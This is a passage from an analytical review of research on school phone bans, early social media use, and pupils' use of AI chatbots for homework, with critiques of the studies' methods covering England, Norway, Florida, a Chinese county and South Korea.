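Neither check can rule out the effect of another change at about the time a child joined. If a girl's parents separated when she was 11, she might get a phone to keep in touch with both of them and also fall behind at school. Covid closed these pupils' schools during their first two years of lower secondary, when many were opening accounts. Children whose parents could not supervise them at home may have joined earlier and learned less. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to early social media use*, the statistician Kevin McConway said he did not find the case for parallel trends entirely convincing.

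The result for English counts slightly against these explanations, because a separation or a school closure should have harmed English too. But time online could have offset that harm, just as it could have offset harm from social media.

The sample and the dates also have weaknesses. Only 28 of the 552 schools contacted agreed to take part, and pupils had to remember when they had opened their first social media account, often four or five years earlier. That date is probably easier to remember than hours of screen time, but a wrong answer still puts a pupil in the wrong group. By grade 10 most of the late joiners had accounts too, so the grade 10 gap measures the effect of joining early, not of social media as a whole.

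*Does Early Access to Social Media Harm Later Learning?*, by Gui and Abbiati, suggests that delaying access could be a simple and cheap policy. Its results support caution about early accounts, but they are weaker evidence than the Facebook study, where the company decided when students got access. In the Italian study, families chose whether to wait. In Science Media Centre NZ's *Kids who start social media earlier may do worse at school* (2026), Cara Swit of the University of Canterbury pointed out that a ban might not have the same benefits as a voluntary delay. Only 16 percent of the Italian pupils waited until grade 9, so most of their classmates were already on social media. An effective ban would keep classmates off it too, which could make waiting easier for a child who would otherwise feel left out.

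## School phone bans in England, Scandinavia and the United States

Schools have introduced phone bans at different times, which makes the bans another staggered rollout, but studies of their effects disagree. After bans, test scores rose in England, stayed the same in Sweden and rose only for girls in Norway. Some of the disagreement may come from problems that a study of AI in schools would also face, such as not knowing exactly when a rule started or whether pupils obeyed it.

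### England, Sweden and Norway

England had no national policy on phones in the 2000s, so schools made their own rules. For *Ill Communication* (2015), Beland and Murphy asked secondary schools in Birmingham, Leicester, London and Manchester what their rules had been since 2000. They counted a school as having a ban if it kept phones off the premises or collected them at the start of the day. Ninety-one schools replied, and Beland and Murphy used difference-in-differences to compare their results in GCSEs, the national exams at age 16, before and after the bans.

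Beland and Murphy (2016) found that exam results rose by 0.07 SD after a school banned phones. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 0.064 SD. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they equate the gain with an extra hour of school a week. The lowest-achieving fifth of pupils gained 0.14 SD and the next fifth 0.10 SD, while the top fifth's results did not change significantly. Nor did results rise significantly in schools where the headteacher said that pupils did not comply well. To check whether schools with bans were already improving, Beland and Murphy repeated the analysis as if each ban had started two years earlier, and found no effect.

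*The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools* (Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors, 2019) used a similar design and found no effect on pupils' performance. The estimate was precise enough to rule out even small gains.

*Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) surveyed Norwegian middle schools about their phone rules and linked the answers to national records of grades and health care. Girls who had a ban from the start of middle school finished with average grades 0.08 SD higher and scored 0.22 SD higher in externally marked mathematics exams. Boys' grades did not change. Bullying fell among both sexes, and girls made two or three fewer visits to specialists for psychological problems during middle school, a fall of almost 60 percent. Abrahamsson suggests that girls benefited more because they used their phones more. Almost 60 percent of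 Norwegian girls of this age spent at least two hours a day on social media, compared with 32 percent of boys.

The mental health result is hard to interpret, because the share of girls with a diagnosis or in treatment did not change. Marginal Revolution's *Did Norwegian schools actually ban cell phones?* (2024) argued that a large benefit should have shown up in diagnoses. Girls already in treatment may have needed fewer appointments, but a 60 percent fall in appointments is a lot to expect from a rule that did not affect their evenings. The post also pointed out that only about 200 schools, fewer than half, had strict bans. The more lenient schools only told pupils to keep their phones on silent during lessons. However, girls' grades improved most in the strict schools, as we would expect if the bans caused the improvement.

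### Missing schools and misremembered dates

Only 21 percent of the schools that Beland and Murphy approached took part. Headteachers whose results had improved after a ban may have been more willing to take part, which would make bans look more effective than they were. In Sweden about 75 percent of schools replied, so this problem should be smaller there. The English sample had only 91 schools, so a few that improved for other reasons could also have affected the estimate. Beland and Murphy asked about new headteachers and other policy changes, and adjusting for these made little difference.

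The dates of the bans are another weak point. As Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, note, all three European studies relied on school leaders to remember when their bans had started. Suppose a school banned phones in 2007 and its results rose by 0.06 SD from that year. The researchers have results from 2001 to 2011:

| Year the headteacher remembers | Average gain in supposed ban years | Average gain in supposed ban-free years | Estimated effect |
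|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (correct) | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 2005 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 2009 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

Dating a ban too early or too late puts some years in the wrong group, which makes the estimate too small. Ordinary forgetfulness could therefore have hidden a gain in Sweden. It could not have produced the gain in England, because headteachers would have had to misdate their bans to the years in which results happened to improve.

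A more likely explanation is that a ban changed less in Sweden. Since 2007 Swedish teachers have had a legal right to take away objects that disturb a lesson. According to *Mobile ban in Swedish schools is not effective* (2019), from IFN, the research institute where two of the authors worked, many teachers may already have banned phones from their classrooms, and others used them for schoolwork. An official ban might then have removed few phones, and some of those may have been useful. The English results run only to 2011, when, as Abrahamsson notes, smartphones barely existed and phones had little value for teaching. Without knowing how much phone use fell in each country, researchers cannot tell whether phones did less harm in Swedish schools or whether the bans there reduced phone use less.

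### High-use and low-use schools in Florida

In 2023, Florida became the first American state to restrict phones in all its public schools. Figlio and Özek studied one of the country's ten largest school districts, which went further than the state law by making pupils keep their phones silenced and in their bags all day. Every school in the district had the ban, so with no unexposed group, they compared schools where pupils had used phones a lot before the ban with schools where pupils had used them less, since a ban should have a larger effect where pupils use phones more.

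They estimated earlier phone use from app location data, comparing activity on ordinary school days with activity on days when only staff came in. Most of the difference should be due to pupils.

In the first year, suspensions rose by 12 percent in the high-use schools relative to the others. In-school suspensions of Black pupils rose by about 30 percent. These increases mostly faded in the second year, and by that spring test scores had risen by 1.1 percentiles (roughly 0.03 SD) more in the high-use schools. Pupils also had fewer unexcused absences, which Figlio and Özek think could explain nearly half the gain in middle and high schools. Figlio called the gains "meaningful but not game-changing" in Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch*.

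The estimate may be too low, because the low-use schools had the ban too and may also have benefited. But Florida introduced a new test in 2022, so Figlio and Özek had only one year of scores from before the ban to check for parallel trends. The law that banned phones also made schools block social media on their networks and teach older pupils about its harms. If these measures had larger effects in schools where pupils used their phones more, the estimate includes those effects too.

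### Lockable pouches in American schools

*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, avoids several of these problems. It examined schools that bought magnetically locking pouches from the company Yondr. Pupils lock their phones in the pouches when they arrive and carry them until the end of the day, when they can unlock them.

Yondr gave the researchers records of 4,607 public schools that had bought its pouches, so they did not have to rely on headteachers to remember when their schools started using them. They mainly used the company's record of each school's starting year, or shipping dates where that was missing. They dropped 351 schools whose dates were too uncertain. They also dropped districts that had received pouches without a record of which schools used them, because some control schools there might have been using pouches.

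To estimate the effect on test scores, the researchers compared 1,777 schools that adopted pouches between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years with about 42,900 that had not. The pouch schools were poorer, more urban and lower-scoring, so the researchers gave more weight to control schools of similar size, location, racial mix and neighbourhood income. After weighting, the two groups had almost the same earlier test scores, even though the weights were not based on scores. The researchers published their plan before the analysis, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results, and used one of the newer methods for staggered rollouts.

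### How much phone use fell

Allcott and colleagues measured phone use separately from its effects. They counted location signals from phones inside school buildings between 10 and 11 a.m., when most pupils are in class, and subtracted the usual activity at weekends and at night. By the third year with pouches, phone activity had fallen by roughly 30 percent relative to control schools. Pupils' phone use probably fell by more than that, because the count includes teachers' phones and a phone can still send signals from inside a pouch.

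Teachers reported a much bigger change. In schools that adopted pouches, they estimated that the share of pupils using phones for personal reasons in class had fallen from 61 to 13 percent. Teachers in schools without pouches, some of which had tightened their own rules, also reported a fall of 25 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 48-point fall in schools with pouches gives a difference-in-differences estimate that pouches reduced use by about 23 points. This estimate is rough because teachers had to recall earlier phone use from memory.

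The study measures the effect of replacing ordinary, often poorly enforced phone rules with locked pouches, rather than the difference between a school without phones and one where pupils can use them freely. Few control schools let pupils use phones freely, and fewer than 5 percent adopted a strict alternative to pouches in any year up to 2025. Before adopting pouches, 62 percent of the pouch schools in the teacher survey required pupils to keep phones out of sight, and 23 percent had no formal policy.

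### Test scores hardly changed

On average, pouches had almost no effect on test scores, and Allcott and colleagues can rule out gains above 0.008 SD, an eighth of the English gain. High-school mathematics scores rose by about 0.024 SD, enough to move an average pupil up by about one percentile. Middle-school scores fell by about 0.012 SD. The researchers suggest that phone use fell less in middle schools, and that younger pupils may have found other ways to distract themselves and each other.

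Even with full compliance, pouches probably would not have raised scores much. Assuming the effect on scores is proportional to the reduction in phone use, removing all phone use would raise scores by at most 0.01 SD if pouches removed 80 percent of it, and by at most 0.04 SD if they removed only 20 percent. The 23-point fall from 61 is a reduction of about 38 percent, which gives a limit of about 0.02 SD.

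Changes in phone policy at the control schools do not seem to be masking an effect. When the researchers limited the control group to schools that reported no change in phone policy in five years, the estimate was still about zero, though its margin of error allowed for a gain of up to about 0.016 SD.

Pouches did not noticeably improve attendance or pupils' self-reported attention in class, or reduce their fear of online bullying. This conflicts with the better attendance in Florida and the fall in bullying in Norway. Allcott and colleagues also cite two studies from other countries with mixed results. In one, test scores rose after a ban across Rio de Janeiro's schools. In the other, classroom restrictions in Chile slightly reduced phone use but did not measurably improve scores.

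Test scores may miss some benefits of phone bans. Charles Longshore, a former assistant principal at an Alabama middle school, told Chalkbeat that scores did not change significantly after pupils had to leave their phones in a lockbox, but that the number he sent to summer school fell from about 80 to 20. Before-and-after figures from one school are weak evidence, since its teachers may also have become more lenient, but they are a reason to collect data on failed courses as well as test scores.

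### The disruptive first year

Suspensions rose by about 16 percent in the year a school adopted pouches, then returned towards their earlier level. Pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year but was 0.16 SD above its starting point by the third. In Florida, suspensions also rose in the first year, and test scores improved in the second. A one-year study of either policy would have made it look worse than it later proved. New rules on AI could cause similar problems at first, while teachers work out how to enforce them and pupils test the limits.

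The recovery in well-being is less certain than the averages suggest, because different schools account for the fall and the rise:

| School year of adoption | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Little change | Some improvement | Significant improvement |
| 2023–24 | No data | No data | Not yet observed |
| 2024–25 | Large fall | Not yet observed | Not yet observed |

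No group of schools in the data went through both the fall in well-being and the recovery. Well-being may recover in the schools that adopted pouches in 2024–25, or those schools may differ from the earlier ones. For example, the first schools to buy pouches may have been those whose staff most wanted them.

The study also has much less data on well-being, with about 3,400 yearly school records compared with about 215,000 for test scores, and the well-being records come only from schools that chose to run the survey. Averaged over all the years, the estimated effect on well-being is a fall of about 0.1 SD, which is not statistically significant. In Zaske (2026), *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*, the study's co-author Thomas Dee called schools' early experience "sobering" but saw signs that benefits could follow as schools adjusted.

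Following schools for longer would help, but researchers are running out of schools to compare them with. Almost two dozen states ban phones by law for the whole school day (Figlio and Özek 2026, in *Education Next*). Florida extended its ban to the full day in elementary and middle schools in 2025. As control schools become stricter, later studies will increasingly compare one ban with another, and the differences in phone use will shrink. Researchers will have the same difficulty with AI if most school systems restrict it within a few years of each other.

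### What a school-hours ban leaves out

None of these studies measures the effect of owning a phone. An American pupil who spends seven hours a day at school for 180 days a year is there for 1,260 hours, or about 22 percent of her waking time. Even if a ban works perfectly, she can use her phone the rest of the time, including late in the evening, when it may reduce her sleep. Abrahamsson gives phone use outside school as the likely reason why bans in Norway did not reduce the number of girls with a diagnosis. The small effects of pouches are therefore compatible with phones at home doing either a lot of harm or no harm.

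The effects of a ban also include the effects of enforcing it. A pupil suspended for using her phone may learn less because she misses lessons, but that loss is irrelevant to a parent deciding whether to buy a child a phone. A school ban also differs from a parent taking one child's phone away, because the ban applies to her friends too. They may talk to her at lunch instead of using their phones, whereas they can keep messaging without her if only she loses hers at home.

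A school rule on AI would leave out even more of pupils' use than a phone ban does. Pupils do much of their schoolwork at home, where a ban on AI tutors in class may not change what they do, and a ban on AI companions in school would not cover evenings and weekends. Researchers cannot tell from phone location data whether a pupil is using a chatbot or watching a video, and the data would not include chatbot use on a school laptop. To find out how far a rule reduced AI use, they would need records from school devices and some measure of the same pupils' AI use at home.

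## AI homework use in a Chinese county, 2022 to 2025

One county in central China has unusually good records of what pupils do at home, because a digital platform logs when they collect and hand in their homework. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used these records in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* to study 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, most of whom started using general-purpose AI chatbots between 2022 and 2025. They estimate that pupils' exam scores fell by a fifth within about six months of starting. This effect is far larger than any in the studies of television, broadband or phones. The estimate depends on starting dates that the pupils chose themselves and later recalled in a survey.

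### Exams, homework and first use

The county has more than a million people and an output per person of slightly under $6,000 a year. The study covers nine schools, which together enroll 90 percent of the county's secondary pupils. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of marks from monthly closed-book exams in every subject. It also supplied weekly homework scores and completion times, measured from when a pupil opened an assignment to when she submitted it. Only pupils in grades 9 and 12 had records for all three school years, because the bureau provided records only from each pupil's current school.

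Nobody had recorded when each pupil first used AI, so the bureau surveyed pupils in late June 2025. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their AI apps before answering. Reported use was close to zero in 2022 and low throughout 2023. It accelerated in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models, and reached about 80 percent by June 2025.

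Strömberg and colleagues used a newer difference-in-differences method for staggered rollouts to compare the pupils who started using AI in each month with pupils who had not used it by June 2025. They express every score as a percentage of the average among pupils not using AI, so a score of 80 is 20% below that average.

### Better homework, worse exams

Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. They spent about 45 minutes on an assignment, down from 64. But their monthly exam scores were 20 percent (1.4 standard deviations) lower. The loss grew for about six months and then levelled off.

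The losses differed between subjects and between groups of pupils:

| | Change in monthly exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | -27% |
| Mathematics and sciences | -22% |
| English | -17% |
| Chinese | -9% |
| Girls | -18% |
| Boys | -22% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | -24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | -17% |
| Lowest-scoring third before AI | -16% |
| Highest-scoring third before AI | -24% |
| Up to one hour of AI use a week | -5% |
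| Five hours or more a week | -30% |

Boys lost more mainly because they reported using AI for more hours. High achievers also lost more, possibly because pupils who used to do their homework carefully had more to lose when they stopped. In the English phone study, by contrast, the weakest pupils gained most from phone bans.

The link with hours of use is weaker evidence that AI caused the losses than it appears, because pupils chose their hours as well as their starting dates. A pupil who has lost interest in school may let AI do more of his homework for that reason.

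### Homework outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues think most of the loss comes from homework outsourcing, in which pupils have AI do an assignment instead of working through it. Pupils who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer did better on both homework and exams. More than half of AI users finished in less than 50 minutes, and these pupils had very high homework scores but very low exam scores.

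Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished in under 50 minutes, which the researchers count as outsourcing, and 50 percent finished in under 45 minutes, which they count as outsourcing fully.

The other 19 percent kept spending about as long on their homework as pupils without AI. Compared with non-users who spent the same time, they had similar exam scores and higher homework scores, so they were probably using AI for their homework. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, which suggests that they were not simply the strongest pupils.

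Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this group. According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, a 2026 essay on the Cognitive Resonance newsletter, The Economist inferred that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently. The essay objects that these pupils learned no more than non-users. On a graph of the results, AI users who spent at least 75 minutes on homework seemed to do better in exams, but Strömberg told the essay's author that this group consisted of only 20 pupils, each in a single month. However, the essay overstates when it claims that half of all pupils had fully outsourced their homework, because the 50 percent figure applies to longer-term AI users. Since about 80 percent of pupils used AI, the share of all pupils was probably no more than 40 percent.

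Making the other users spend longer on homework might not restore their scores. The pupils who kept working may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn from a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that schools may need to teach pupils how to use AI as well as monitor their time.

### Two sets of entrance-exam results

Chinese pupils take a high-school entrance exam, the Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9 and a college entrance exam, the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12. Experts outside the schools write and mark both. The study's best-known results are losses of 24 percent on the Zhongkao and 18 percent on the Gaokao, but these apply only to pupils who said they had started using AI at least two years earlier. The average user lost much less:

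| | Zhongkao | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| All users, difference-in-differences | -7% | -7% |
| All users, adjusting for earlier scores and background | -5% | -5% |
| Users for two years or more, difference-in-differences | -24% | -18% |
| Users for two years or more, adjusting for background | -23% | -14% |

*The 50 Percent Problem* at one point describes the 24 and 18 percent losses as drops in overall performance, but later attributes them to the correct group.

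Strömberg and colleagues do not report how many pupils had used AI for two years. They have entrance-exam scores for 8,341 pupils, about 6,500 of whom used AI. Grade 9 users lost 7 percent on average and two-year users lost 24 percent, so if AI helped nobody, two-year users were at most roughly 29 percent of grade 9 users. The real share was probably much smaller, since few pupils used AI before 2024.

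Losses on these entrance exams could well build up slowly, because the exams cover several years of lessons and a pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it. But the evidence is weaker than for the monthly exams. Pupils sit each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to measure the change from an earlier monthly exam and could not check whether the two groups' entrance-exam scores had been moving in parallel. For the grade 12 pupils, they could at least check the 2022 Zhongkao, where future users and non-users had almost identical scores.

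### Pupils chose when to start

The American government's licensing freeze determined when many cities got television, and Facebook decided when each college got access to its site. In the Chinese county, no outside event determined when a pupil started using AI. The newer methods for staggered rollouts don't solve this problem, because they still assume parallel trends. That assumption is harder to defend when pupils may have started when they did for reasons that also affected their outcomes.

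In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of children left behind by parents who move away for work. Many Chinese parents do this, and their children's schoolwork suffers. If a girl turns to a chatbot because her mother is no longer there to help with homework, her marks might have fallen even without the chatbot.

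Strömberg and colleagues found that before future users started using AI, their exam scores were within about 0.2 percent of other pupils' scores and moved in parallel with them. This is good evidence against the idea that weaker or declining pupils were the ones who took up AI. It cannot rule out another change that happened when a pupil started using AI, such as a parent's departure.

Their better answer is that non-users almost never have such a large fall. They write that only five pupils without AI saw their average score drop by more than 20 percent over six months. In an appendix note, they report that a fall of 12 or more points occurred in 4 of 212,370 observations. This is hard to reconcile with the five pupils, but such a fall is extremely rare by either figure. If family troubles often caused losses this large, some should have shown up in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils were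 not using AI.

Smaller problems could still account for part of the estimated loss. Suppose one in four new users had a problem at home that would have lowered their scores by 8 percent even without AI. That would account for 2 percentage points of the average loss, so the true effect of AI would be 18 percent instead of 20. To explain the whole loss, nearly every new user would need a problem worse than almost any seen among non-users. Demombynes also thinks such problems probably played only a very minor part.

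The release of DeepSeek's models allows another test. Many pupils who started using AI in January 2025 probably did so because a new chatbot was in the news, not because something had gone wrong at home. If such troubles inflate the estimated losses, these pupils should show smaller losses after the same number of months than pupils who started when chatbots were less in the news. The comparison would be imperfect because the tools were also improving, but the researchers already have the data for it.

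To check whether the loss arose because teachers changed their monthly exams as more pupils used AI, Strömberg and colleagues looked at exams in which all the county's schools used the same papers. They found a similar loss of about 23 percent. They also found no clear spillovers onto pupils who never used AI. Going from a class with no AI users to one where everyone else used AI was associated with a change of -1.1 points in a non-user's score (95 percent confidence interval about -3.3 to 1.1). Spillovers of a few points are therefore possible, but they would not overturn the main result.

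### Starting dates that are hard to believe

This study relies on teenagers' memories of when they started using AI, much as the European studies of phone bans relied on headteachers' memories, which were a weak point. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if many pupils had reported starting later than they did, their scores would have begun falling before the reported date, which did not happen. If pupils gave dates that were too early, perhaps because they registered an account and ignored it for months, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it did.

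The researchers do not discuss a third kind of error. A pupil who knows that his marks fell last spring may conclude that he started using AI then. This would make his scores seem to fall just after he started, whatever the real cause. Looking up the registration date would prevent this, but the researchers could not observe whether pupils did so.

The earliest reported dates are particularly doubtful. The study includes pupils who said they started using generative AI in September or October 2022, and estimates that such early users had lost about 25 percent by early 2023. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, and pupils in mainland China could reach it only by getting around a ban. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, launched in August 2023. Some of these pupils may have misremembered the date or counted an older homework app as AI.

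This matters most for the entrance exams. Anyone who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed. The losses of 24 and 18 percent therefore depend on the least believable dates in the study. The monthly exam results are less vulnerable, because most users started much later.

The family income data also look wrong. About half of the families supposedly live on less than 500 yuan a month (roughly $70), in a county where output per person is about $500 a month, so the similar incomes of users and non-users are only weak evidence that the two groups were comparable. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the study measures homework time only indirectly and gives little information about the quality of the exams.

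### Is such a large effect plausible?

A loss of 1.4 SD would move an average pupil down to about the 8th percentile. Demombynes calls this loss extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

The loss in SDs is large partly because pupils' averages across seven to nine subjects vary less than their marks in any one subject, so the same loss in marks amounts to more SDs. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD, still about two and a half times the loss in grades that Malamud and Pop-Eleches found after Romanian families won computer vouchers.

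The change in homework time seems too small to explain it. Pupils in the county spend 42 to 44 hours a week in class and on their main homework, and Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI reduced this by 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or 5 to 6 percent. They reply that practice teaches more per hour than most kinds of study, and that pupils who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource other schoolwork too. Pupils who skip practice may also understand less of the next lesson.

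The results for two-year users are harder to explain. Their Zhongkao loss is roughly 0.75 SD, measured against the spread in a single subject. The Italian study of early social media use equated 0.2 SD with about six months of schooling. By that rough conversion, these pupils lost nearly two years of learning in about two years, despite spending 35 hours a week in class.

Strömberg and colleagues estimated AI's effect on the whole county by multiplying the average loss per user by the share of pupils using AI. They calculate that AI lowered the county's average monthly exam score by 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024, and that the total reached 9.9 percent by June 2025. If the estimates are right, the county's scores should have fallen, but neither Strömberg and colleagues nor the commentators compare these calculated losses with the county's actual average in each month.

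The education bureau has the marks needed to make that comparison, although a harder exam paper could also lower the average. The provincial entrance exams would be a more independent check. If the 78 percent of pupils who used AI lost an average of 7 percent, the county's average would fall by about 5.5 percent. Researchers could use the exam results to see whether the county had fallen behind others in the province where fewer pupils used AI. But if pupils everywhere adopted AI at the same rate, the county's position would not change even if all of them learned less.

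Strömberg and colleagues suggest that teachers may not have noticed the losses because each usually sees a pupil's marks in only one subject. Even without AI, individual marks fall this much in about 4 percent of observations. But a teacher with 50 to 60 pupils also sees the class average, where individual ups and downs largely cancel out. A fall of around 10 percent in that average should have been much easier to notice, unless the teacher blamed a difficult exam.

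### What two randomized trials found

Two trials assigned access to AI at random, which avoids the problem of chosen starting dates. The first, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), involved about 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils and gave some of them access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Those with an unrestricted chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 percent worse on a closed-book test afterwards. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

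The trial strongly supports the idea that getting answers from AI during practice can reduce learning. Strömberg and colleagues also cite its 17 percent loss as support for the size of their 20 percent estimate, but percentages of an average mark are not comparable between tests. Losing 6 marks is a 20 percent loss if the average is 30, but 10 percent if it is 60. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that Turkish pupils with the hints scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the unrestricted chatbot. Because the hints removed most of the harm, the 17 percent loss was probably about 0.2 SD, a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics.

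The trials also differ from the Chinese study in timing. The Turkish pupils did worse in the same 90-minute session, while the Chinese losses took about six months to develop. Strömberg and colleagues suggest the Turkish losses came sooner because the chatbot already had the homework questions loaded, whereas the Chinese pupils had to work out how to get answers from general-purpose tools.

Contractor and Reyes found that AI improved learning in their own trial. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the computer rooms, chosen at random, allowed AI. Students in those rooms scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, although this gain was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level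 (p = 0.068).

Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI rooms were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody appears to have broken the rules on the test a week later.

The two groups at Middlebury spent about the same time on the task, which may explain why the result differs from the Chinese one. The students had nothing to gain by finishing early, whereas a 13-year-old at home can paste in a question, copy the answer and go out to play. The Middlebury students used AI most often to explain concepts, and only 9 percent of the AI users had it do the work for them without also using it to learn. Those students scored 0.24 SD lower than students without AI on a test a week later, but there were only six or seven of them, so the estimate is very imprecise.

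These trials make it plausible that AI has opposite effects depending on how pupils use it. They do not show the effects of years of use, and the Middlebury students were adults at a selective college.

### Using the release of ChatGPT instead

Researchers can study a longer period by using a chatbot's release date instead of each pupil's starting date. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. As the first section described, it compared word problems with graph problems, which are harder to enter into a chatbot.

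Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31 percent among high-school pupils, 27 percent among college students and 9 percent among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change in grade 5. In college placement tests, students also answered word problems faster than before when unsupervised, but not when supervised. This makes it unlikely that they had just become quicker at mathematics.

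Students also seem to have learned less. In supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 44 percent). In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the supervised result as a fall from about 80 percent correct to about 60 percent, but a 25 percent fall in the odds would lower 80 percent only to 75 percent, since the odds would go from 4:1 to 3:1.

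A fall from 80 to 75 percent is roughly 0.16 SD by a common conversion, less than a fifth of the Chinese loss in mathematics. The two estimates measure different things, since the American one averages over all students, whether or not they used AI, and would not detect any harm that affected both types of problem equally. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the Chinese estimate may be too high, or that conditions in the county made AI unusually harmful.

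The American study also has weaknesses. As FutureEd notes, the researchers could not see whether students were using AI. The result on learning comes from only 6,698 answers by people taking college placement tests, so it does not show that younger pupils learned less. But the study has an advantage over the Chinese one because OpenAI chose the release date without regard to any student's marks or family troubles.

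## National AI programmes in schools: South Korea and Estonia

A government that introduces AI in schools also chooses the date without regard to any one pupil's marks. If it starts with some grades or regions, the others could serve as a comparison group, as the markets that got television late did. South Korea and Estonia both launched national programmes in 2025, but neither has yet produced an estimate of how AI affected pupils. The way the two countries introduced AI will make a good estimate hard to get.

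### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's AI digital textbooks test pupils as they work and adapt the material to their answers. The first, for mathematics, English and informatics, reached classrooms in March 2025. The Korea Herald's *AI textbook in classrooms* reports that the education ministry had approved 76 textbooks, for grades 3, 4 and 7 and the first year of high school.

South Korean politicians were already fighting over AI textbooks before the school year began. Around the end of 2024, the National Assembly voted to reclassify them as supplementary material, which would leave their use to school principals, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). They still had textbook status when the school year started, but schools could choose whether to adopt them. Financial News' *AI Textbook, Ultimately Loses Textbook Status* (2025) reported that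 the Assembly passed another bill on 4 August 2025, which removed that status.

Adoption varied widely between regions. The first column below counts schools that, by mid-February 2025, had chosen an AI textbook or planned to, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education* and *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks*. The second counts only schools that had completed the approval process, according to the same newspaper's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts*.

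| | Chosen or planned | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Daegu | 98% | 50% |
| Seoul | 24% | 6.4% |
| Sejong | 8% | 1% |
| Whole country | 32% | 17% |

The share of schools that had adopted the textbooks or planned to was 49 percent in Gangwon, 45 percent in North Gyeongsang, 10 percent in South Gyeongsang and 9 percent in South Jeolla. These figures overstate how many pupils had the textbooks, because they include schools that used them in only one subject.

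### Comparing grades and regions in Korea

In Daegu in 2025, most fourth-graders could have an AI textbook and fifth-graders could not. In Sejong, few pupils in either grade had one. Researchers could compare the change in fourth-graders' scores with the change in fifth-graders' scores in Daegu, then subtract the same comparison for Sejong. Economists call this a triple difference. Here is an example with invented scores:

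| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu, grade 4 | 500 | 506 | +6 |
| Daegu, grade 5 | 510 | 512 | +2 |
| Sejong, grade 4 | 505 | 508 | +3 |
| Sejong, grade 5 | 515 | 516 | +1 |

Grade 4 gained 4 points more than grade 5 in Daegu and 2 points more in Sejong, so the estimated effect is 2 points. Adoption was 90 percentage points higher in Daegu, so the estimated effect in a school that adopted is about 2.2 points. The subtraction removes anything that affected all pupils in Daegu equally, such as a better-run education office, or fourth-graders equally in both regions, such as an easier test. It can't remove anything else that affected only fourth-graders in Daegu.

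Comparing South Korean regions by their use of AI textbooks could mislead, because adoption followed regional politics. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education* notes that Daegu had given 75 percent of its votes to Yoon Suk-yeol, the conservative president who made AI textbooks central to his education policy, while Sejong is more liberal. An education office that persuaded nearly every school to adopt the textbooks may also have given those grades extra devices, teacher training and attention. Funding could have widened the gap between regions, since government auditors found that the ministry had expected regional education offices to pay for the subscriptions from their general grants and had not consulted them first, according to The Asia Business Daily.

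Daegu is also only one region, so comparing it with Sejong has the same weakness as the Notel television study. Using all 17 regions would help, though 17 is still a small number. Regions like Gangwon, where about half the schools adopted, have many schools to compare, but each school chose whether to adopt, so selection is again a problem.

The textbooks had official status for only one term, and some teachers may have hardly used them. In a December 2024 union survey of 2,626 teachers, 98.5 percent felt unprepared, according to The Sun's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks*. Breeze in Flow's *South Korea reverses AI textbook policy after public and legal pushback* reports that network failures delayed lessons and that some classes went back to paper in the middle of the term.

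Suppose a full year with an AI textbook would raise scores by 0.10 SD. If pupils had half a year, and only half the classes in adopting schools used the software, the difference between Daegu and Sejong would be 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.02 SD. The American study of phone pouches could detect effects of that size, but it had data from more than 40,000 schools. A comparison of two Korean regions would probably find no effect even if the textbooks worked.

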